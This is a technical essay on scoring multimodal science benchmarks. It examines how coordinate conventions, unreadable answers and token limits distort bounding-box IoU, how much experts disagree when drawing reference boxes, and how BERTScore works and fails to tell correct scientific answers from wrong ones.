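| Pixels | [32, 32, 320, 320] | 0.34 |
| Hundredths of the image | [5, 5, 50, 50] | 0 |
| Fractions of the image | [0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 0 |

The pixel answer is the easiest to misread. All four numbers are plausible as thousandths, so nothing looks wrong, and the score of 0.34 looks like that of a model that has roughly located the object.

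*ExpVG* also describes a variant that divides pixel coordinates by a fixed 1,280, regardless of image size, which turns this box into [0.025, 0.025, 0.25, 0.25]. A program that read these numbers as fractions of the image would give the perfect box an overlap score of 0.19.

Swapping x and y can lower the score even more. SFE's reference for the sample car is [0.32, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30], with x first. A model that locates the car exactly but writes y first answers [0.15, 0.32, 0.30, 0.40], which is scored as a box spanning 0.15 to 0.30 horizontally. The car's left edge is at 0.32, so the boxes don't overlap and the IoU is 0.

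Swapping the x and y coordinates reflects the box across the diagonal from the top left of the image to the bottom right. A square box centred on that diagonal doesn't change, so a developer who tests the scoring program on only one such box would miss the error.

The y-first order is common. Google's developer documentation for Gemini describes boxes as [ymin, xmin, ymax, xmax], on a scale from 0 to 1,000. *WADE* (2026), a benchmark for finding floating waste, uses the same format for every model it tests. SFE's prompt asks for the opposite order and a different scale. That might explain why Gemini-2.0-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 0.91 and 0.99 in English, although both had higher average judge scores than Qwen2.5-VL. This would be easy to check by swapping the coordinates in their saved answers and rerunning the scoring program.

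Dukre and colleagues did this kind of check for scale. None of MedSG-Bench's questions specifies a coordinate system, and some Qwen models write boxes in thousandths. So the team scored one set of answers from each of several Qwen3.5 models twice, reading the coordinates first as pixels and then as thousandths. An answer without a readable box scored 0 both times.

| Model | Readable answers | IoU as pixels | IoU as thousandths |
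|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.04 | 13.05 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98% | 2.64 | 13.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85% | 1.55 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 66% | 4.52 | 4.55 |

The 9B model's score rose more than twelvefold, to 13 out of 100, without any change in its answers. That score is still poor, so the convention explains only part of the problem. The researchers couldn't repeat the check for the 9B and 27B models' runs with reasoning, which supplied the scores in their main comparison, because they hadn't kept the answers.

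This is better evidence about MedSG-Bench than about SFE, whose prompt specifies the origin and scale of the coordinates. A model that follows instructions well can convert its coordinates to that scale. Qwen2.5-VL seems to have done so. Its technical report (Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes training on pixel coordinates, yet the model got the highest score when SFE required fractions. But SFE's prompt isn't entirely clear either, because it first calls the question open-ended and tells the model to answer "using a phrase", then asks for lists of numbers in square brackets.

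Benchmark designers have dealt with models' different coordinate conventions either by asking each model for boxes in a format that suits it or by converting the answers afterwards. *Point-It-Out* (2025), a test of locating objects for robots, takes the first approach. It asks GPT models for fractions with x first, but asks Qwen models only for a box in JSON, a standard data format. The GPT prompt actually says "normalized integers" between 0 and 1, which taken literally would allow only 0 and 1. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, takes the second approach and uses thousandths. It multiplies the coordinates from the model GeoChat by ten, because GeoChat gives coordinates in hundredths, and rescales the pixel coordinates from the model GeoLLaVA.

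Conversion is fairer as long as the designers fix each model's rule in advance. If they tried several conventions on every answer and kept the best score, some bad boxes would get credit by luck.

Even when they use the same convention, scoring programs differ in how much they repair malformed answers. Suppose a model gives the bottom right corner of the sample car first, as [0.40, 0.30, 0.32, 0.15]. *IoU-PD* (2026), which presents a training method for locating objects, puts coordinates into a valid order before scoring, so this answer would get full marks. *RSLiveBench-UAV* treats such a box as invalid. Either rule is defensible, but a model that often makes this mistake would score very differently under the two.

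### Unreadable answers

The execution success rate is supposed to separate problems of format from problems of perception. If unreadable answers count as 0, then

$$\text{mean IoU} = \text{execution success rate} \times \text{mean IoU of the readable answers}$$

When unreadable boxes score 0, mean IoU doesn't distinguish formatting problems from localization problems. A model that writes readable boxes 40% of the time, with an average IoU of 0.5 when it does, has a mean IoU of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A model that always writes readable boxes but places them badly can also have a mean IoU of 0.2, though it needs better localization rather than better formatting.

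If the program drops unreadable answers from the average instead, the first model gets 0.5. *WADE* counts them as failures so that they aren't dropped unnoticed. SFE's scoring program drops them, which explains why Gemini-2.5-Pro has a dash in the results and not a 0. Unreadable answers therefore can't have lowered the other models' IoU to 4.26. If anything, dropping them raises the score of a model that gives readable answers only for the easy images.

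*Scientists' First Exam* leaves the execution success rate out of its results tables, so readers can't tell how large this effect is. An IoU of 5 could come from 13 readable answers or from 3.

A high success rate shows that the program found four numbers in most answers, but not that it interpreted them correctly. Every answer from Qwen3.5-9B was readable, yet the model's IoU was still 1.04 when the program treated coordinates given in thousandths as pixels.

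Dukre and colleagues attribute the 4B model's low score when it reasoned first, 4.52, mainly to format failures, since only 66% of its answers were readable. By the formula, the readable answers alone averaged 6.8 (4.52 divided by 0.66). If the unreadable answers would have been about as good, perfect formatting would have raised the score by only about two points, and most of the problem was inaccurate boxes.

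### The token limit

Four coordinates take only a few dozen tokens, so SFE's 1,024-token limit was more than enough for a model that answers immediately. But Gemini-2.5-Pro writes out its reasoning first, which counts towards the limit, and it often used all 1,024 tokens before reaching an answer. It has no IoU score for the box tasks, and its judge average of 8.04 was by far the lowest of the 16 models.

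The model still scored 84 on counting the chains in a protein, the highest of any model in English, but it scored 0 on estimating a star's temperature. The most likely reason is that counting chains took less reasoning, so the model answered before the cut-off.

The researchers then ran three Gemini models again with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | IoU, 1,024 tokens | IoU, 16,384 tokens | Judge average, 1,024 | Judge average, 16,384 |
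|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.91 | 1.44 | 29.49 | 33.75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.99 | 3.17 | 28.03 | 40.29 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | none | 16.00 | 8.04 | 46.15 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro went from last place to a higher judge average than any model in the main experiment. Its earlier score of 8.04 was therefore almost entirely a result of the test settings rather than its scientific ability.

With the longer token limit, Gemini-2.5-Pro's IoU is 16.00, about what two perfect answers out of 13 would give if the rest scored zero. That is still below the 24.49 that Qwen2.5-VL scored under the short limit. The extra tokens raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's judge average by 12 points but barely improved its boxes. The token limit therefore explains Gemini-2.5-Pro's missing score, but not why IoU scores are generally low.

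### Training, small objects and perception

Training on boxes greatly raises a model's IoU. In Dukre and colleagues' comparison, no model without such training for MedSG-Bench's tasks exceeded an IoU of 21, though some had more than 70 billion parameters. After training on about 150,000 examples with boxes and written explanations, Qwen3.5-27B reached 77.24 and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B reached 74.96. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model trained on boxes alone reached 72.55. The explanations added only the 3.56 points mentioned above, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the task.

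The untrained models in this comparison are open models with at most 78 billion parameters, so leading closed models might do much better.

The experiment doesn't show that the models could already see the lesions and only had to learn to write boxes. The training examples cover the same eight tasks as the test, so the models also learned what the targets look like and where they tend to be. Researchers could help separate these skills by drawing a plain red rectangle on a blank image and asking the model for its coordinates. A model that fails has a problem with writing boxes, but if it succeeds and still misses ships in radar images, the problem is with radar images.

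Output format may have contributed to the ranking in SFE, though the evidence is indirect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored almost nine times as high as LLaVA-OneVision-72B on SFE (24.49 to 2.84). On MedSG-Bench, where Dukre and colleagues added format instructions specific to each model, the two models scored almost the same (13.35 and 13.21). The two benchmarks have very different images and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

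Small objects may also contribute to low scores, since an error of a few pixels can reduce a small object's IoU to 0. This affects every model, but especially those that shrink large images before processing them, because a ship ten pixels long may then cover only two or three. However, Qwen2.5-VL scored 24.49 on the same images as the other models, so the objects can't all have been too small to find.

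*UHR-Micro* (2026), a benchmark of tiny targets in very large satellite images, uses a softer score for this reason:

$$S = \mathrm{IoU} + 0.5\,(1-\mathrm{IoU})\,C\,\Lambda$$

Here $C$ measures how close the centres of the two boxes are, and $\Lambda$ how similar their areas are. Together they can restore up to half of what a box loses for poor overlap. If a box misses a car by a pixel or two, its IoU is 0, but with $C\Lambda$ = 0.6 its score would be 0.30. This is sensible if the box is meant to direct a human analyst to the right place, but less so if another program will measure whatever is inside it, because that program would be measuring the road beside the car.

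An average IoU also doesn't show whether a model makes many near misses or a few direct hits. On one MedSG-Bench task, finding where a small patch of an image comes from, Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 26.45, but only 6.3% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5. On object tracking, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28.39, and 24.5% of its boxes reached 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was usually in the right area but imprecise, while Qwen3.5-27B was either right or nowhere near, as one would expect if it often copied the box in the question. *RSLiveBench-UAV* reports only the share above 0.5, and by that measure Qwen3.5-27B would look about four times as good. Benchmarks should report both the average and the share, since a program can compute both from the same IoU scores.

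Even the best trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged only 60.14 on finding the same structure in a different view of the body, compared with 91.87 on finding patches. The lower score probably reflects a real difficulty in perception, because a structure can look quite different from another angle, while the patch task mostly requires matching appearances.

### Regions without sharp edges

A storm has no definite edge, whereas a ship has one even if radar blurs it. Suppose rainfall is 100 mm at the centre of a storm and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 100 km. A meteorologist who counts everything above 50 mm as heavy rain draws a circle with a radius of 50 km. One who uses 40 mm draws a circle with a radius of 60 km. The IoU of the two circles is 50² / 60² = 0.69, and the boxes around them have the same IoU. Neither meteorologist has made a mistake, but a model that agreed perfectly with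 one of them would score only 0.69 against the other.

Experts disagree by about this much on real images. In *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark* (Menze et al., 2015), up to four raters outlined the parts of brain tumours in MRI scans. Their agreement, measured by the Dice coefficient, ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 depending on the part, which is equivalent to an IoU of 0.59 to 0.74.

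Experts can also disagree about whether there is an object at all. LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest scans in which four radiologists marked lung nodules (Armato et al., 2011). Each could revise their marks after seeing the others' marks. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 that way. If the reference came from just one radiologist, a model could score zero on a nodule because it agreed with the other three.

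In microscope images of cells, small differences in where the border is drawn often lower the IoU, especially for small cells. If two biologists outline the same square cell one pixel apart on every side, and the larger outline is 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 18² / 20² = 0.81. If the larger outline is 8 pixels wide, the IoU is 6² / 8² = 0.56.

Disagreement like this can't explain SFE's results. It might limit a perfect model's IoU to 60 or 70, but not to 4, and ships and cars are easier to outline than tumours. It matters much more for models that already score well. At an IoU of 77, part of the gap to 100 may come from the experts' uncertainty rather than the model's error.

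In 2024, Metrics Reloaded, an international group of image analysis specialists, published a catalogue of such problems, *Understanding Metric-Related Pitfalls in Image Analysis Validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues). It covers small structures, uncertain reference outlines and missing values, such as SFE's unreadable answers.

It also warns about shapes that a box represents badly. Suppose one line of thunderstorms runs from the south-west corner of a square region to the north-east corner, and another from the north-west to the south-east. Both have the same bounding box, so the IoU of the boxes is 1, although the storms overlap only where they cross. A meteorologist would consider it a serious error to confuse the two. A high box IoU is therefore weak evidence that the model traced the right weather front, river or blood vessel.

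The group's companion paper, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), recommends choosing a score based on properties of the problem, such as object size and whether exact boundaries matter. One option for outlines is the normalized surface distance, the share of the two boundaries that lies within a set tolerance of each other. Researchers can base the tolerance on how far apart experts' outlines usually are, so that the score doesn't penalize a model for differences that also exist between experts.

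For boxes, the simplest remedy is to have a second expert draw them on the same images and report the IoU between the two experts next to the model's. A model's IoU of 65 is excellent if the experts reach 68, but mediocre if they reach 95. The second expert could probably draw the boxes for SFE's 13 box questions in less than an hour.

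## How BERTScore compares two texts

A bounding box is a set of numbers, so a program can compare two boxes with simple arithmetic. The traditional way to compare phrases and paragraphs is to count the words they share. BLEU, long the standard score in machine translation, is essentially the fraction of the answer's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference answer. ROUGE, common for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference occurs in the answer.

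Both scores are low for a correct paraphrase that uses different words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means almost the same thing but shares only the word "cars" with it. "People like visiting places abroad" shares two words, so it gets the higher BLEU score, although it isn't about cars.

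BLEU scores also change little when an answer swaps cause and effect. If "A because B" becomes "B because A", and A and B are long clauses, nearly all the short word sequences stay the same.

BERTScore uses embeddings to give credit for similar words as well as identical ones.

### The algorithm

1. A program splits both texts into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while unfamiliar ones break into frequent sequences of letters. "Bandgap", as SFE's sample reference spells it, might become "band" and "gap".
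2. An encoder, which is a language model that reads a whole text at once, turns each token into an embedding of several hundred numbers or more. The original encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. The embedding depends on the context, so "band" in "band gap" gets different numbers from "band" in "rubber band".
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the answer.
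4. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text.
5. It averages the similarities of these matches.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, where 5 is the length of each vector.

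If the reference has tokens $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the answer has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the scores are

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall ($R$) drops when the answer leaves out something in the reference, and precision ($P$) drops when it adds something not in the reference. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use, and *Scientists' First Exam* uses it.

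BERTScore uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with its best match in the other text even if other tokens have the same match. Three words of an answer can all match a single word of the reference. An alternative is to find the best overall assignment between the two texts, as the Hungarian algorithm does for boxes. Zhang and colleagues tested such a method on translations into English from seven languages. In the simplest set-up, greedy matching agreed better with human ratings for six languages and was 0.001 behind for Turkish, so the simpler method seems good enough.

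### A wrong answer and a correct paraphrase

Suppose the reference is "direct band gap" and a model answers "indirect band gap". The cosines in this table are illustrative and don't come from a real encoder:

| | indirect | band | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **direct** | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| **band** | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| **gap** | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The best matches are 0.85, 0.97 and 0.97, whichever text the program starts from. Precision and recall are therefore both (0.85 + 0.97 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.93, and so is F1.

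"Direct" and "indirect" get similar embeddings because BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden words from their context, and either word fits well in "the material has a ___ band gap". The similarity between the two occurrences of "band" is slightly less than 1 because the words around them differ.

An F1 of 0.93 looks almost perfect, but with some encoders even unrelated sentences get high scores. According to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks Python software, good and bad examples get very similar numbers from RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues introduced baseline rescaling. They paired up random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and encoder, and took the average BERTScore as the baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

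$$\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

For the default English encoder, $b$ is about 0.83. This value follows from an example on the PyPI page for the authors' BERTScore software, where the same texts score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. The rescaled score of "indirect band gap" is therefore (0.93 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.59.

Rescaling doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. It sets 0 to the average score for two unrelated sentences. A wrong answer about band gaps is still related to a reference answer about band gaps, so it will usually score well above 0.

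Now suppose another model answers "the band edges coincide in momentum". This is correct, since it is what "direct" means. Its best matches, again illustrative, are:

| Word in the answer | the | band | edges | coincide | in | momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match in the reference | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Precision is the average of these similarities, 0.845. For recall, "direct" matches "coincide" (0.83), "band" matches "band" (0.93) and "gap" matches "edges" (0.88), and their average is 0.88. F1 is 0.86, or 0.19 after rescaling.

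The wrong answer gets 0.59 and the right one 0.19. Counting shared words ranks them in the same order, with an F1 of 0.67 for the wrong answer and 0.22 for the right one. BERTScore was meant to fix this problem but doesn't here, because the wrong answer swaps just one word of the reference for a closely related one, while the right answer has almost no words in common with it.

The cosines are made up, but Zhang and colleagues found real cases of both errors when they ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to a reference. One translation said that a lack of English, rather than German, kept people out of the job market. Human raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had the equivalent 5 ft 11 in. The raters ranked that one 124th and BERTScore ranked it 551st.

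BERTScore can distinguish some opposites. In an example from the software company Lightning AI, the reference is "the weather is freezing" and the candidates are "it is cold today" and "it is warm outside". Each candidate shares only "is" with the reference, so ROUGE gives them identical scores, but BERTScore gives them different scores.

### Weighting rare words

In the basic version, "the" counts as much as "direct". An optional setting gives each token a weight, the inverse document frequency (idf), based on how rare it is among the reference answers:

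$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\left(\text{share of reference answers that contain } w\right)$$

Recall then becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j\cos(x_i,y_j)}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)}$$

Precision works the same way, with the weights still taken from the references.

In the band-gap example, the effect depends on the rest of the test. If every reference contains "band gap", half with "direct" and half with "indirect", the weights of "band" and "gap" are −log 1 = 0. Only "direct" or "indirect" then affects the score, and the F1 of the wrong answer drops from 0.93 to 0.85.

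In a broad benchmark, "band" and "gap" are rare too. Suppose 8 of 126 references contain these words and 4 contain "direct". The weights are then 2.76 for "band" and "gap" and 3.45 for "direct", and the weighted recall is 0.92, close to the unweighted 0.93. Weighting could therefore help if researchers scored each of SFE's tasks separately, but with so few questions per task, the weights would be unreliable. The PyPI page includes a warning about small sets of references for the same reason.

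### Settings that change the score

The encoder affects the score more than any other setting. BERTScore's PyPI page lists about 130 supported models. The default is RoBERTa-large for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese and a multilingual BERT for most other languages. SciBERT, an encoder trained on research papers, is available for scientific English, but the user has to select it. The page recommends DeBERTa, a newer model, over the default because its scores agree better with human ratings.

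Results for three translation systems in Zhang and colleagues' paper show how misleading raw scores can be. The baselines here follow from the other two columns:

| Translation | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.61 |
| English to French | 0.890 | 0.706 | 0.63 |
| German to English | 0.943 | 0.664 | 0.83 |

The system that translates into English has by far the highest raw score. After rescaling, it is level with the English–German system and behind the English–French one. Most of its lead came from the encoder, because BERTScore used RoBERTa-large for English and multilingual BERT for German and French.

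Each layer of an encoder also produces its own embeddings, and the program has to take them from one layer. Agreement with human ratings is usually best in the middle layers and drops in the last few. The defaults are layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for BERT-base. Zhang and colleagues chose these layers using ratings of news translations from 2016, so a different layer might work better for scientific answers, but testing this would require expert ratings of such answers.

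The default encoders accept at most 510 tokens, and the program cuts off the rest of any longer text. If a model wrote 600 tokens of reasoning before the correct conclusion, which SFE's 1,024-token limit allows, BERTScore with a default encoder would not compare that conclusion with the reference.

Small technical differences can change a BERTScore. With RoBERTa, double spaces create extra tokens, and a faster version of the tokenizer gives different scores. There are also other implementations of BERTScore, including modern-bert-score, which has its own table of baselines.

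Papers also differ in which of the three scores they report. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, used DeBERTa and reported precision, which had worked better than the alternatives in early tests. Its BERTScores therefore use a different encoder and a different formula from those in a paper that used the defaults.

So raw scores from different benchmarks can't be compared. *MSEarth* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on figures from Earth science papers, reports BERTScores of 88.6 to 90.4 out of 100 for short answers. *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (Zheng, Chen and Qi, 2026) reports about 0.58 to 0.62 for descriptions of materials images. On SFE's open questions in English, all models but one scored between 0.645 and 0.714. These scores don't show that models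 are better at Earth science than at materials science, because none of the three papers names the encoder in its description of the metrics.

SFE's scores most likely come from an encoder other than the default English one. They are very unlikely to be raw scores from the default encoder, because they are well below 0.83, its average for unrelated sentences. They probably aren't rescaled scores from it either, because a rescaled 0.69 corresponds to a raw score of 0.95, which would require answers that nearly repeat the reference. If SFE used multilingual BERT, with a baseline somewhere near 0.62, a raw score of 0.69 would be only 0.18 after rescaling.

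The official BERTScore software prints a short code that records the encoder, layer, weighting, rescaling and version. Papers that report BERTScore should include this code, as recommended on the package's PyPI page.

### The original validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on translations, using human ratings from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation that covered 149 translation systems and 14 language pairs. For individual sentences, they measured BERTScore's agreement with the raters by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the two order every pair of translations the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

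| Translation into English from | BLEU | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Russian | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.264 |

A correlation of 0.550 means that BERTScore ordered about 78% of the pairs as the raters did, compared with about 71% for BLEU. For Chinese, the figures are about 63% and 59%. BERTScore was clearly better in 2018, but it still got many pairs wrong.

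Ranking whole systems is easier, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the raters was already 0.971, and BERTScore's was 0.999. The exception was Turkish to English, with only five systems, where BERTScore had a lower correlation than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657).

The second test is closer to SFE because it involved describing images. It used twelve systems that wrote captions for photographs in a 2015 competition. For each system, people had judged how often its captions were at least as good as human ones. These are the correlations with that share:

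| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.02 |
| ROUGE | 0.09 |
| BERTScore, precision | −0.11 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore, recall with rare words weighted | 0.92 |

For captions, recall did very well but F1, which SFE reports, did badly, possibly because people care more about whether a caption mentions the important things than about whether it adds others. Recall also did better than precision for shortened texts, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.36 respectively with ratings of how well the meaning survived. The caption results are imprecise because they cover only twelve systems. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for F1 and 0.6 to 1.0 for recall.

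A third test used pairs of questions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The metric had to score real paraphrases higher than pairs with different meanings. BERTScore did so in 69% of comparisons and BLEU in 53%, where chance would be 50%. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 76% and BLEU 71%. Contextual embeddings therefore capture some word order, but not reliably.

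None of these raters were checking scientific claims. The tests are good evidence that BERTScore measured translation quality better than BLEU did, but much weaker evidence that it can separate right answers about a band structure from wrong ones.

### How BERTScore differs from other text metrics

BERTScore is easy to confuse with whole-text cosine similarity because both use embeddings. BERTScore matches individual words and calculates precision and recall, while whole-text similarity represents each text by a single embedding and takes one cosine. Zheng and colleagues report both for the same answers. Their whole-text embeddings have 384 numbers regardless of the text's length. The overall whole-text scores range from 0.65 to 0.70, somewhat higher than the BERTScores, but the two can't be compared because their scales are unrelated. An advantage of BERTScore is that a researcher can look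 up which words matched to find out why an answer scored badly.

Trained metrics such as BLEURT also start from BERT, but their developers then train the model to predict human ratings. BERTScore needs no such training, which makes it easier to apply to a new field. A trained metric could learn that "direct" and "indirect" are very different answers, but only if its training data include such cases.

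The test with reordered questions shows how much the training data matter. A BERT model trained on ordinary pairs of questions got only 35% of the comparisons right, worse than chance, because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. After training on reordered pairs as well, it got 83% right, compared with 69% for BERTScore. FactCC, a metric that checks summaries for factual errors, uses a BERT model trained in a similar way, on summaries into which a program had inserted errors.

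Other metrics, such as SPICE, extract facts and compare those. SPICE breaks each image caption down into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then measures how many of these the two captions share. For the band-gap task, a similar metric could reduce each answer to a gap type and a k-point. It would then mark "indirect" as wrong when the reference answer is "direct", however similar the embeddings of the two words are. Extraction is difficult, though, because the program would have to recognise "the band edges coincide in momentum" as a direct gap. Even for everyday photographs, SPICE's correlation with human judgments of captions was 0.76, lower than the 0.89 for BERTScore's recall.

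## What BERTScore registers and misses in scientific answers

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore mainly on news translations and photo captions. Scientific answers are a harder test because their correctness often depends on a single number or chemical formula. *Scientists' First Exam* reports both a BERTScore and a judge's score for each model on the open questions, so readers can check whether the two methods at least agree about which models are better.

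### The open questions in Scientists' First Exam

These are some of the results in English:

| Model | BERTScore | Judge's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.694 | 48.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.714 | 46.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.710 | 46.06 |
| o1 | 0.70 | 44.81 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 0.707 | 35.48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 0.70 | 29.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.645 | 20.58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.548 | 12.50 |

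Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores mostly reflect the token limit. The other 15 models have BERTScores between 0.645 and 0.714, and 13 of them are between 0.688 and 0.714. The judge's scores for these models range from 20.6 to 48.9.

The narrow range matters because BERTScore also ranks the models quite differently from the judge. The judge ranked o3 first, but BERTScore ranked it tenth of 15. Llama-3.2-Vision has a slightly higher BERTScore than o3, although the judge scored it 20 points lower. Five models share a BERTScore of 0.70, but their scores from the judge range from 29 to 45.

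Spearman's rank correlation summarises this. It is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these 15 models it is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.75. (The paper rounds some BERTScores to two decimals, which could move the correlation by about 0.1 either way.)

Much of this agreement comes from the weakest models. Adding Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is last on both scores, raises the correlation to 0.49, while removing Qwen2.5-VL lowers it to 0.24. BERTScore is therefore more useful for identifying very weak models than for ranking the rest.

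In Chinese, the correlation for the same 15 models is higher, at 0.55, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clear exception. It got the highest score from the judge, 46.73, but the fourth-lowest BERTScore, 0.671. In English, it got nearly the same score from the judge and the second-highest BERTScore. Its Chinese answers may have differed from the references in length, format or language without being any worse.

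Gemini-2.5-Pro's results show how little BERTScore can drop when answers are incomplete. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the model's BERTScore was 0.704 and its score from the judge was 37.46. With the shorter limit, its score from the judge was two thirds lower, but its BERTScore was only 22% lower. Unfinished reasoning about a band structure contains many of the same words as a finished answer, so it can still get a fairly high BERTScore. The official software gives a blank answer 0, so blank answers alone could explain the 22% drop if about one answer in five were blank.

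### Descriptions of materials figures

CSMBench, Zheng and colleagues' materials science benchmark, requires much longer answers. It has 1,041 figures from 432 journal articles. A model receives each figure with its caption and has to write a description of 100 to 300 words. The reference is the article's own text about the figure. A program collected the paragraphs that mention the figure, dropped those that also discuss other figures, merged the rest and kept only texts of 100 to 300 tokens. Experts then removed flowcharts and plain statistical charts.

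The judge uses the same version of GPT-4o as SFE and a prompt taken from it. CSMBench also has a multiple-choice task, in which the model picks the right caption for a figure from four options.

| Model | BERTScore | Judge's score (out of 10) | Right captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.621 | 7.94 | 90.4% |
| Doubao-1.6-vision | 0.582 | 7.36 | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.621 | 7.22 | 93.4% |
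| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.624 | 6.49 | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.618 | 6.43 | 88.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.609 | 5.97 | 81.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.608 | 5.89 | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.622 | 5.74 | 72.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.607 | 4.98 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.583 | 4.88 | 77.1% |

Doubao has the lowest BERTScore and the second-highest judge's score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, narrowly beats GPT-5.1 on BERTScore but trails it by more than two points with the judge. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ the number of models, the rank correlation is

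$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 120}{10\times 99}\approx 0.27$$

Doubao contributes 64 of the 120 because its two ranks are eight places apart. Without Doubao, the correlation would be 0.65. With only ten models, one unusual writing style can change the correlation substantially.

GPT-5.1's average BERTScore also depends on a number that may be a misprint. Zheng and colleagues sort the figures into four physical scales and average the scores across them. GPT-5.1 scores 0.6613 at the mesoscale (structures of about a micrometre, such as pores and cracks) and between 0.5975 and 0.6129 at the other three. That is the highest mesoscale BERTScore in the table, yet the table marks Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.6232 in bold as the best in its group. If the true value is 0.6113, one digit away, GPT-5.1's average drops from 0.621 to 0.608 and the rank correlation drops from 0.27 to 0.16.

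The low correlation doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. The caption task can help because it is scored against an answer key, without a judge or embeddings. It also tests details that matter in science. GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong captions by changing the instrument, the material or a number in the correct caption, for example 1,050 °C to 950 °C.

Across the ten models, the share of captions chosen correctly has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the judge's score and −0.08 with BERTScore. Doubao was the best at choosing captions but came last on BERTScore, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the second worst at choosing captions but came second on BERTScore. This is fairly good evidence that the judge measured some aspect of figure understanding that BERTScore missed, although the sample is small and choosing a caption is a different skill from writing a description.

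### Wrong numbers, units, negations and names

BERTScore averages over all the tokens of a text, so an error's weight depends on how many tokens it changes and hardly at all on how much it matters. Suppose an answer repeats a reference of $n$ tokens except for one wrong word. If the matching tokens have a similarity of $s_0$ and the wrong word has a similarity of $s$, the error lowers the score by

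$$\frac{s_0-s}{n}$$

In the earlier band-gap example, $s_0$ was 0.97 and $s$ was 0.85. Writing "indirect" for "direct" therefore costs 0.04 in a reference of three tokens, 0.005 in one of 25 and 0.001 in one of 100, which is the average length of SFE's reference answers. The difference in BERTScore between o3 and Llama-3.2-Vision is about 0.006. A model could reverse the conclusion of every long answer and lose less than that. (The wrong word also changes the embeddings of its neighbours slightly, so the real cost is a little higher.)

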